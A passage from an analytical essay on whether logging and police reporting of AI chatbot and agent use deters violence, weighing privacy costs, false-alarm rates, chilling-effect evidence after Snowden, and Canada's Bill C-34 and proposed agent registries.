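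| San Francisco, Anthropic's chief executive | Anthropic | 14 August | No arrest or charge |
| Lee County, the sheriff's office | Anthropic | 26 September | Felony charge |
| Namyangju, Anthropic's headquarters | Anthropic | 24 November | No explosives found |

In the San Antonio case, the FBI alerted the local police, but Tom's Hardware doesn't specify who alerted the FBI. The provider made the report in the other four cases.

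These users wrote openly about violence, and the published accounts contain no sign that any of them tried to conceal it. They differ greatly from a person who keeps his intentions to himself and gives an agent a few routine tasks.

It is also hard to tell which of the five reports, if any, stopped an attack. The Florida man's guilty plea establishes that he made threats, but only some people who threaten a former partner go on to attack. Finding a weapon, a planned date or a journey to the target would be much stronger evidence that a report had stopped an attack. The woman in Lee County allegedly mentioned a gun, and the user in San Francisco claimed to have bought one, but police neither arrested nor charged him.

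The existence of a record did not deter any of the five people from writing their messages. Publicity about their cases might deter others. After the arrest in Lee County, Florida, the sheriff told a local television station that what people share with an AI system is "never truly anonymous". The man in Namyangju typed his threat two months later, but he may never have heard of the American case, and a person swearing at a chatbot is probably not thinking about other people's arrests.

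A better candidate for a prevented attack would be one described by FBI director Kash Patel. In a podcast interview reported by Futurism, he claimed that the FBI had stopped "a school massacre in North Carolina" because of a tip from private companies building AI infrastructure. Patel didn't identify the school, the suspect or the companies in the quoted remark, and Futurism treats it with suspicion. Without a matching charge or police statement, the claim remains unverified. Even if it is true, the tip may have been based on something other than a chatbot conversation.

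### People who leave no case

The people in these cases prepared violence on a service that kept records, so record-keeping does not deter everyone. They could have learned about the records from the provider's terms, and Van Rootselaar had even lost an account. But the cases don't show how many other people records have deterred, because someone who drops the idea of an attack for fear of the log doesn't appear in a police file or a newspaper.

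Let $N$ be the number of people who consider using a recorded AI service to prepare an attack, $d$ the share of them whom the record deters, and $c$ the chance that a person who goes ahead ends up in a public case. The expected number of public cases is then

$$K = N\,(1-d)\,c.$$

Suppose $c$ is one half and reporters find ten cases. If 20 people considered using the service, the record deterred none of them. If 200 people considered it, the record deterred 180, or 90%. Reporters would find the same ten cases either way. Finding another ten wouldn't show how many people the record deterred, because $N$ would still be unknown.

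A fall in the number of cases would be as hard to interpret as a fall in referrals. The chance $c$ also varies from person to person. An attacker who uses a self-hosted model or destroys his devices may never enter the collection, because nobody will learn that AI was involved. Journalists and police also investigate a mass shooting much more thoroughly than a plan that someone quietly abandons. The public cases therefore probably overrepresent careless people and people who expected to die, and a log is unlikely to deter either group. Judging deterrence from these cases alone would make it look weaker than it is.

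Prevented attacks can also be missing from the public record. Mother Jones interviewed specialists in threat assessment, who judge whether a person who seems dangerous is likely to attack. One had seen the effects of chatbots in about half a dozen recent cases. His evidence came from confidential investigations, so cases like these may never become public, even if someone intervened in time.

OpenAI's products have hundreds of millions of users, according to O'Leary, so some attackers will have a ChatGPT account for the same reasons as everybody else. Having an account doesn't show that the chatbot contributed to the attack, or that the attacker ever considered the risk of leaving a record.

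### Data on the people who gave up

Van Rootselaar reacted to a ban by opening another account and hiding her intentions. OpenAI and other providers already hold some of the information needed to learn whether that reaction is typical or rare. A provider could count the users it banned for violent content in a given month and report how many came back, how many resumed the same behaviour and how many it never saw again.

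It would still be unclear which of the users who never came back had given up and which had gone elsewhere. An independent body could help distinguish them by comparing the banned accounts with later police records, under strict legal controls and without giving researchers the names. The comparison would also show how often banned users go on to commit violence. Without that figure, it's impossible to tell whether OpenAI overlooked an obvious danger in June 2025 or one account among thousands that looked much like it.

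After the shooting, Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, told reporters that the authorities needed to understand which conversations police can't currently see, paNOW reported.

A provider could run an experiment to measure the effect of warning people. It would tell randomly chosen users, before they start a conversation or give an agent a task, that it keeps a record and reports serious threats to the police. Everyone else would see the usual screen. Both groups would face the same detection and referral rules, so the provider wouldn't have to ignore a threat for the research.

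The groups would have to be enormous. Suppose that one user in 100,000 has a conversation about violence that reviewers consider serious in the course of a year, and that the warning prevents 30% of them. With ten million users in each group, the provider should expect about 100 such conversations without the warning and 70 with it. If the conversations are independent, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about

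$$\sqrt{100 + 70} \approx 13,$$

so a difference of 30 would be reasonably convincing. With one million users in each group, the expected numbers would be ten and seven, and the provider could learn almost nothing from them.

Even the large experiment would measure only conversations. Some users might keep their plans but stop writing about them, or disguise what they write, as Van Rootselaar reportedly did. For agents, a provider could also count the tasks that people abandon after seeing the warning, but most of those would be harmless tasks dropped because the warning made people uncomfortable. The provider would again need to find out what happened later.

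Interviews could reach people whom neither newspapers nor courts would otherwise count. Threat assessment teams meet people who planned an attack and stopped, and a researcher could ask whether they knew about the provider's records and what they did as a result. Comparing their answers with what is known about attackers would give a rough measure of deterrence. In an invented study, 20 of 40 people who stopped had known about the records, compared with 10 of 40 who attacked. The odds ratio would be

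$$\frac{20/20}{10/30} = 3,$$

which is the pattern that deterrence would produce. It could also arise because cautious people are more likely both to read about data retention and to abandon an attack. The answers to the second question would therefore matter more than the ratio. If people who gave up could describe a purchase or a message they had decided against because of the record, that would be much better evidence than the fact that they had known about it. Some would misremember or try to please the interviewer, and people who gave up without ever meeting a threat assessment team would still be missing.

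Providers could also publish the outcomes of their reports to the police. The police rarely have to explain a case to a company, but they could share a few basic facts, such as whether they found the person, and whether that person had a weapon or had made any preparations. Readers of the published figures could then distinguish abusive messages to a chatbot from cases in which someone was preparing to kill.

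## What traceability costs ordinary users

A provider that warns users that it keeps records has to warn all of them, and very few have violent plans. Some users will give up lawful tasks because they think someone is watching, which is known as a chilling effect. Others may have their errands exposed in a leak, or get a visit from the police over a short story they were writing. The best measurements of chilling effects come from the use of Wikipedia and Google after sudden news about surveillance.

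### Reading and searching after June 2013

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had copied from America's National Security Agency. The documents revealed how much internet traffic the agency could collect. The surveillance was already years old, so any sudden change in people's behaviour that month was probably a response to learning about it.

Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, used this timing in *Chilling Effects* (2016). He took 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects that the Department of Homeland Security tracked on social media, such as al-Qaeda and dirty bombs, and followed their monthly readership for 32 months. This kind of study is called an interrupted time series, and its basic form is

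$$V_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t-T) D_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $V_t$ is the number of views in month $t$, $T$ is the month of the disclosures, and $D_t$ is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the trend before the disclosures, $\beta_2$ is any sudden jump or drop, $\beta_3$ is any change in the trend afterwards, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random variation.

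Penney found both a sudden drop in readership and a worse trend afterward. Monthly views had risen to about 3 million just before the disclosures, then fell about 27%, to about 2.2 million, within two months. They were still below 2.5 million in August 2014. The comparison articles, about American security agencies, lost far fewer readers.

The weak point is that news events also affect how many people read articles about terrorism. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent many readers to those articles just before the disclosures, and some would have stopped reading them by the summer anyway. Wars cause similar surges, and a comparison with articles about security agencies can't fully correct for them.

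Marthews and Tucker covered more subjects in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, first released in 2014. They used Google Trends data on 282 search terms in 11 countries, and asked people to rate how likely each term was to get them into trouble with the American government or to embarrass them. Searches for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble fell by only about 5% or less. A later version covered the United States and 40 of its trading partners and also found a drop in health searches.

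Google Trends measures a term's relative popularity, so these results don't show how many searches people gave up. Some people may have moved to another search engine. Sören Preibusch, who studied the same period in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015), concluded that the public's behaviour had hardly changed.

News of surveillance therefore probably discourages some lawful reading, but it is uncertain how much and for how long. The health result is the most worrying, because deterring someone from looking up a symptom makes nobody safer.

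Even if a warning discourages only a small share of lawful users, it can affect many people. Suppose a provider warns 1.2 billion users that it logs their agents' actions, and one in a hundred gives up a lawful task, for a total of 12 million abandoned tasks. If one user in a million is planning violence and the warning deters 30% of them from using the agent, it deters 360 people, or one for about every 33,000 lawful tasks abandoned. Most people would accept that exchange if the tasks were shoe orders and the 360 would otherwise have killed someone. It looks much worse if many of the tasks were medical appointments and most of the 360 placed their orders without the agent.

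### What people keep from an AI system

There is much less evidence about AI. Osman (2026), in *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears*, reports an August 2025 poll in which 83% of Canadians were worried about their privacy when it came to AI. In an earlier survey for Canada's privacy commissioner, 40% believed businesses respected their privacy rights and 62% believed the government did.

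These polls measure worry, which may not change how people use chatbots. They don't measure what people have stopped telling a chatbot, or which tasks they would avoid giving an agent if they expected the police to see the log.

In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, law professor Robert Diab argues that if users believe anything they type could trigger a police report, they will change some conversations and stop having others. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* raises the same concern about people who use chatbots for mental health support. Both are reasonable predictions rather than measured effects.

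OpenAI could use data it may already have to test whether people avoid sensitive subjects when they know their conversations might be read. In February 2026, Canadians learned from the news from Tumbler Ridge that OpenAI's staff sometimes read users' conversations, much as people had learned about the National Security Agency's surveillance from Snowden's documents. If the prediction is right, Canadians should have raised subjects such as depression, drugs and abuse less often in the following weeks, while asking about cooking as often as before. Outside researchers can't easily do this study because there is no public index like Google Trends for private conversations.

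The effect may be weak. Emily Laidlaw, a cybersecurity law specialist, told Osman that people treat a chatbot like a diary or a friend. Someone who never thinks about the log won't hold anything back because of it, but it won't deter him from misuse either.

### What an agent's log gives away

A search history might show that a woman looked for domestic violence shelters. An agent's log could show which shelter she wrote to, what she told the staff, when they agreed to meet her and which bus ticket she bought. To arrange this, the agent may have read her inbox and calendar, so the log may also contain messages from friends who never agreed to the provider's terms.

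A woman with a violent partner may have more to fear from him than from the police. He may know her password or share her payment card, and he could learn from the log where she is going. A long retention period is dangerous for her even if the provider never discloses anything.

If a journalist's source uses an agent to send a document, a log of the recipient's address and the time may be enough for his employer to identify him. A record that a dissident booked a meeting room is stronger evidence against him than a record that he searched for the venue. Many people look up diseases they don't have, but few book clinic appointments out of curiosity, so a booking at an HIV clinic also reveals more about a person's health than a search for HIV.

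People often discover they need privacy only after the record exists. A woman may have used her agent for a year of ordinary shopping before her partner became violent. Even if a private mode was available from the start, turning it on now won't erase the record of that year.

### When records leak or change hands

South Korea's real-name rule gave large websites a reason to collect identity data. In July 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users, most of the country's population, from Nate and Cyworld, two services run by the same company. They took names, phone numbers and encrypted national identity numbers, which are much harder to change than passwords.

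Newer systems have also put users' identity documents at risk. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that intruders at one of its suppliers might have seen the identity documents of about 70,000 users. Many had submitted the documents to dispute Discord's estimate of their age.

Records kept for one purpose can also be used for another. The copyright case that stopped OpenAI from erasing deleted chats had nothing to do with users' safety, and the court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. In Nebraska in 2022, police used a warrant to get Facebook messages in which a mother and her teenage daughter discussed abortion pills. A court later sent the mother to prison. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, told Osman that once a government can demand personal information, it will always find a reason it needs more.

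Under a repressive government, legal demands for user data can themselves endanger users. In 2004, the Chinese journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo account to send a copy of a government censorship order to a website abroad. Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities information about the account, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Yahoo said it had followed local law. A provider with customers in many countries will face similar demands for action logs, which could show everyone a dissident's agent has contacted.

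### A million false alarms

A provider that searches its logs for signs of danger will also flag innocent people. The following example uses OpenAI's September 2026 figure of 1.2 billion weekly users. It assumes that one user in a million is planning violence, and that a detector catches 90% of those users but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

Let $p$ be the share of users who are planning violence, $r$ the share of them that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of other users that it wrongly flags. The share of alerts that are right is

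$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Of the 1,200 people planning violence, the detector flags 1,080. It also flags about 1.2 million innocent users, though that is only one in a thousand of them. As a result, fewer than one alert in a thousand identifies someone planning violence.

Human review can change this a great deal. The table assumes reviewers keep nine in ten true alerts and compares two rates at which they dismiss false ones.

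| Stage | Planning violence | Innocent | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detector alone | 1,080 | 1,200,000 | 0.09% |
| Reviewers wrongly uphold 1 false alert in 100 | 972 | 12,000 | 7.5% |
| Reviewers wrongly uphold 1 false alert in 1,000 | 972 | 1,200 | 45% |

With the less careful reviewers, the police would visit about 12 innocent people for every person planning violence. Reviewing every alert once, at five minutes each, would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 people working for a year. If the detector produced a batch that size every week, the provider would need about 2,600 reviewers, who would spend nearly all their time reading innocent people's private conversations.

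Reviewers may also make the same mistakes as the detector, because both see the same text. A convincing murder scene that the software wrongly flagged may also mislead a person who has five minutes to read it. Fazl Barez, a safety researcher at the University of Oxford, told TechCentral.ie that current technology can't reliably distinguish a novelist from a scientist or someone planning a real crime. He thinks a credible threat becomes visible only in patterns across several sessions. Looking for those patterns would probably reduce false alarms, but the provider would have to keep sessions for longer and connect them, which would add to the other burdens on users.

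Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, also warns in the same article that monitoring tools could flag minority groups more often because of bias in the tools' training data. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of one group and 0.1% of everyone else, an innocent member of that group would be three times as likely to have a stranger read their conversations.

Violent plans are even harder to detect from the errands people give agents. Suppose the detector sees only orders and bookings, and catches 10% of the people planning violence with the same false-positive rate. It would flag 120 of them along with 1.2 million innocent users, so about one alert in 10,000 would be correct.

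OpenAI made a little over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, far fewer than in any row of the table. Either its rules must be much stricter than the invented detector's, or people who reveal violent plans to ChatGPT must be much rarer than one in a million. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how many alerts there were and what happened to the people referred.

A false alarm that reaches the police can do serious harm. Van Dort notes that officers who arrive unexpectedly may startle people and that the encounter can escalate. The visit in Namyangju, over what the man called a joke, could have escalated in the same way.

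### Should providers have to report threats?

After Tumbler Ridge, Canadians began to argue about whether the law should require AI companies to report threats to the police. Supporters think a company with commercial interests should not decide alone whether to report a threat.

Van Dort makes one of the more detailed proposals, based on American child protection law, which requires online services to report child exploitation material to a national tip line once they know about it. A service that fails to report can be fined up to $850,000, depending on its size. Under her proposal, providers would report serious threats to a similar tip line, and a body of experts would decide which ones the police should see. She also points to Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires hosting services to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens somebody's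 life or safety, though it is less clear that a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

Diab thinks these precedents are misleading. A service that finds an illegal image has usually found evidence of a crime, but a provider that reads a violent conversation has to predict what someone will do. Mental health professionals struggle with such predictions even when they know a patient's history and whether he can get a weapon, and a provider usually has only the text. In Tumbler Ridge, by contrast, the police knew about the shooter's mental health crises and had once seized guns from the home, then later returned them to their lawful owner.

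He also expects companies to report too much to protect themselves. A panel of experts would filter out some of the reports, but it would work from the same fragments of text, and providers would still have to scan millions of conversations to produce the reports. He prefers voluntary standards that companies develop with the police and health professionals. In March 2026, OpenAI promised the Canadian government that it would set up a direct line to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and re-examine its old cases.

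In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, University of Ottawa law professor Michael Geist argues that a duty to report users to the police would presumably extend to email, text messages and cloud documents, since technology companies carry those too. This objection is particularly strong for agents, because a single errand may involve all three. Geist would instead require companies to publish their rules for contacting the police and how often they do so.

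Laidlaw wants online safety law to cover chatbots and thinks police should hear about serious concerns before a threat is imminent. But she told Osman that the government would have to define the threshold very narrowly. Taylor Owen of McGill University, who advises the government on online safety, accepts the privacy concerns but points out that companies already monitor conversations and the public doesn't know how or on what terms.

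Owen's point weakens the privacy objection in a case like Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI's staff had already read the conversations, so the only further intrusion would have been the report itself. A duty to report only threats that trained reviewers had judged serious would avoid most of the 1.2 million false alarms in the example. The number of people affected would depend on how many users providers ban for violence after human review, which OpenAI doesn't publish.

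Such a duty could also discourage providers from looking for threats. Van Dort's model, like the child protection law, would not require them to search, so a company that reviewed fewer conversations would have less to report and less to be held responsible for. Adding a duty to search would remove that incentive, but it would also bring back the false alarms.

### What Canada's bills would do

The Canadian government has decided, for now, not to require companies to notify police. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which the heritage minister introduced on 10 June, would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate social media and chatbots. The commission would have to publish non-binding guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP. The threshold is "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person, even if the danger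 is not imminent. This is lower than the threshold OpenAI used in June 2025.

Chatbot companies would have to tell the commission what criteria they use for contacting the police, how often they do it, which forces they contact and in what circumstances. They would have to publish much of this but leave out the circumstances. The minister would have to start a review within three years of the relevant section taking effect, and its report would have to recommend whether to make notifying the police compulsory.

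The review may lack the most useful information because the bill doesn't require companies to find out what happened after a notification. Accredited researchers could ask for some of the data behind the companies' reports, which might help if the police agreed to share outcomes.

Geist (2026), in *Everything All At Once*, welcomes the choice of transparency over compulsory reporting. The Government of Canada argues in its official summary, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, that voluntary action by digital services has not kept pace with online harm, so it is a little odd that contacting the police would remain voluntary. British Columbia's attorney general wanted a stronger bill, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

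Critics on the other side think the bill will increase surveillance even without a duty to report. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, which a Canadian civil liberties group has republished, argues that unclear obligations and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to monitor more chats and disclose more of them to the police. The argument is stronger on monitoring than on disclosure. Under the bill, companies need not search for harmful content, but a chatbot must interrupt the conversation and offer crisis help if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. A company can hardly do that without software that recognises such statements, and once it has the software, it needs to do little more to disclose them.

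The bill barely applies to errands that agents run. Ordering five ordinary products doesn't express an intention to hurt anybody, and the bill's category of other online services excludes websites that mainly sell goods. It also doesn't require anyone to keep a general log of what an agent did.

In early December 2026, the heritage committee was still studying the bill. Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* reports that the minister would consider "reasonable" amendments. The bill must then pass its remaining stages in both houses of Parliament, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026). The government would also choose when its provisions take effect, so the guidelines could take a long time to arrive.

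A separate Canadian bill on police access to data could matter more for traceability. The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026) reports that the bill would require electronic service providers to keep more metadata about their customers and give police and intelligence agents easier access to it. In some cases, officials could demand information without a warrant. The House of Commons has approved the bill, and on 25 November the Senate proposed amendments, including one to clarify what counts as a security weakness.

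If the law covered agent providers, their metadata might include login times and network addresses. More than 20 civil society groups have asked the prime minister to intervene. Matt Hatfield of OpenMedia, a Canadian digital rights group, objects to a "filing cabinet" of data on millions of people not suspected of a crime.

### Do pseudonyms remove the trade-off?

Supporters of agent registries have a reply to many of these worries. Under the plan by Hadfield and colleagues, a shop would see a code instead of the user's name, which only a lawful request would reveal. The police could then identify an attacker while honest users stayed anonymous.

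Pseudonymous codes would considerably reduce some of the loss of privacy. Shops could not combine their records by comparing the codes, and a thief who broke into a shop's database would not learn customers' names from the codes. A clinic's website could confirm that a registered person was responsible for an agent without learning who it was. The benefit would be smaller for purchases, since a delivery address can identify the customer.

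The people who stopped reading about al-Qaeda on Wikipedia in 2013, however, presumably weren't afraid of Wikipedia. If they feared the American government, a code it could decode would not have reassured them much. Pseudonyms also would not protect the woman whose partner knows her password. For someone in Shi Tao's position, "lawful disclosure" means disclosure under the law of the government he is trying to avoid.

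The system would also have to be compulsory to cover careful attackers, so millions of people would have to identify themselves before using an agent for anything, however trivial. The registry would link every code to a name, which would make it a much more attractive target than any single shop.

Suppose a registry has a 2% chance each year of a serious breach. Over ten years, the chance of at least one is

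$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18.$$

Splitting the information needed to identify a person between two organisations would make it harder to steal. If each organisation had an independent 2% chance of a breach each year, the chance of thieves getting both halves in the same year would be 0.04%. The chance of that happening at some point in ten years would be about 0.4%. A government could still compel both organisations to hand over their halves if they were in its territory. Putting one abroad would make that harder, but it would also delay police trying to stop an attack.

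Some people can't register at all. The World Bank estimated that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity in the early 2020s. Others have documents but can't get to them, such as a trafficking victim whose passport was taken or a woman whose partner keeps her papers. If platforms refused unregistered agents, these people would lose a tool that others use to find housing and medical care. Letting someone else vouch for them would exclude fewer people, but an attacker could register the same way.

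Showing shops a pseudonym instead of a name gives users more privacy, but mainly from platforms. It would do little for people who fear their own government or someone at home.

### Checks on a few kinds of purchase

Identity checks could instead apply only to unusually dangerous transactions, as European law already requires for some explosives precursors. Ordinary errands would need no registry, and users could not avoid the check by switching tools.

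False alarms would also become more manageable. Suppose 50,000 people in a country buy a restricted chemical each year and five of them are planning an attack. With the same detector as before, the authorities would get an average of 4.5 true alerts and about 50 false ones. About one alert in 12 would be correct, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 when the provider searched everyone. Only the 50,000 buyers would have to identify themselves, and many of them would be businesses that sellers already question.

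Such a list would miss many attackers because they need nothing on it. They might only rent a van or message a victim. But signed identities and logs would probably deter few people from doing these things anyway. Giving up universal registration would therefore sacrifice less protection than it first appears, though investigators would lose some leads.

Narrow checks also tend to expand. After someone uses an ordinary product in an attack, legislators will want to add it to the list, and a list that eventually included kitchen knives and van hire would cover nearly everyone again. A legislature could slow this by requiring evidence for each addition and making the checks expire unless it renewed them.
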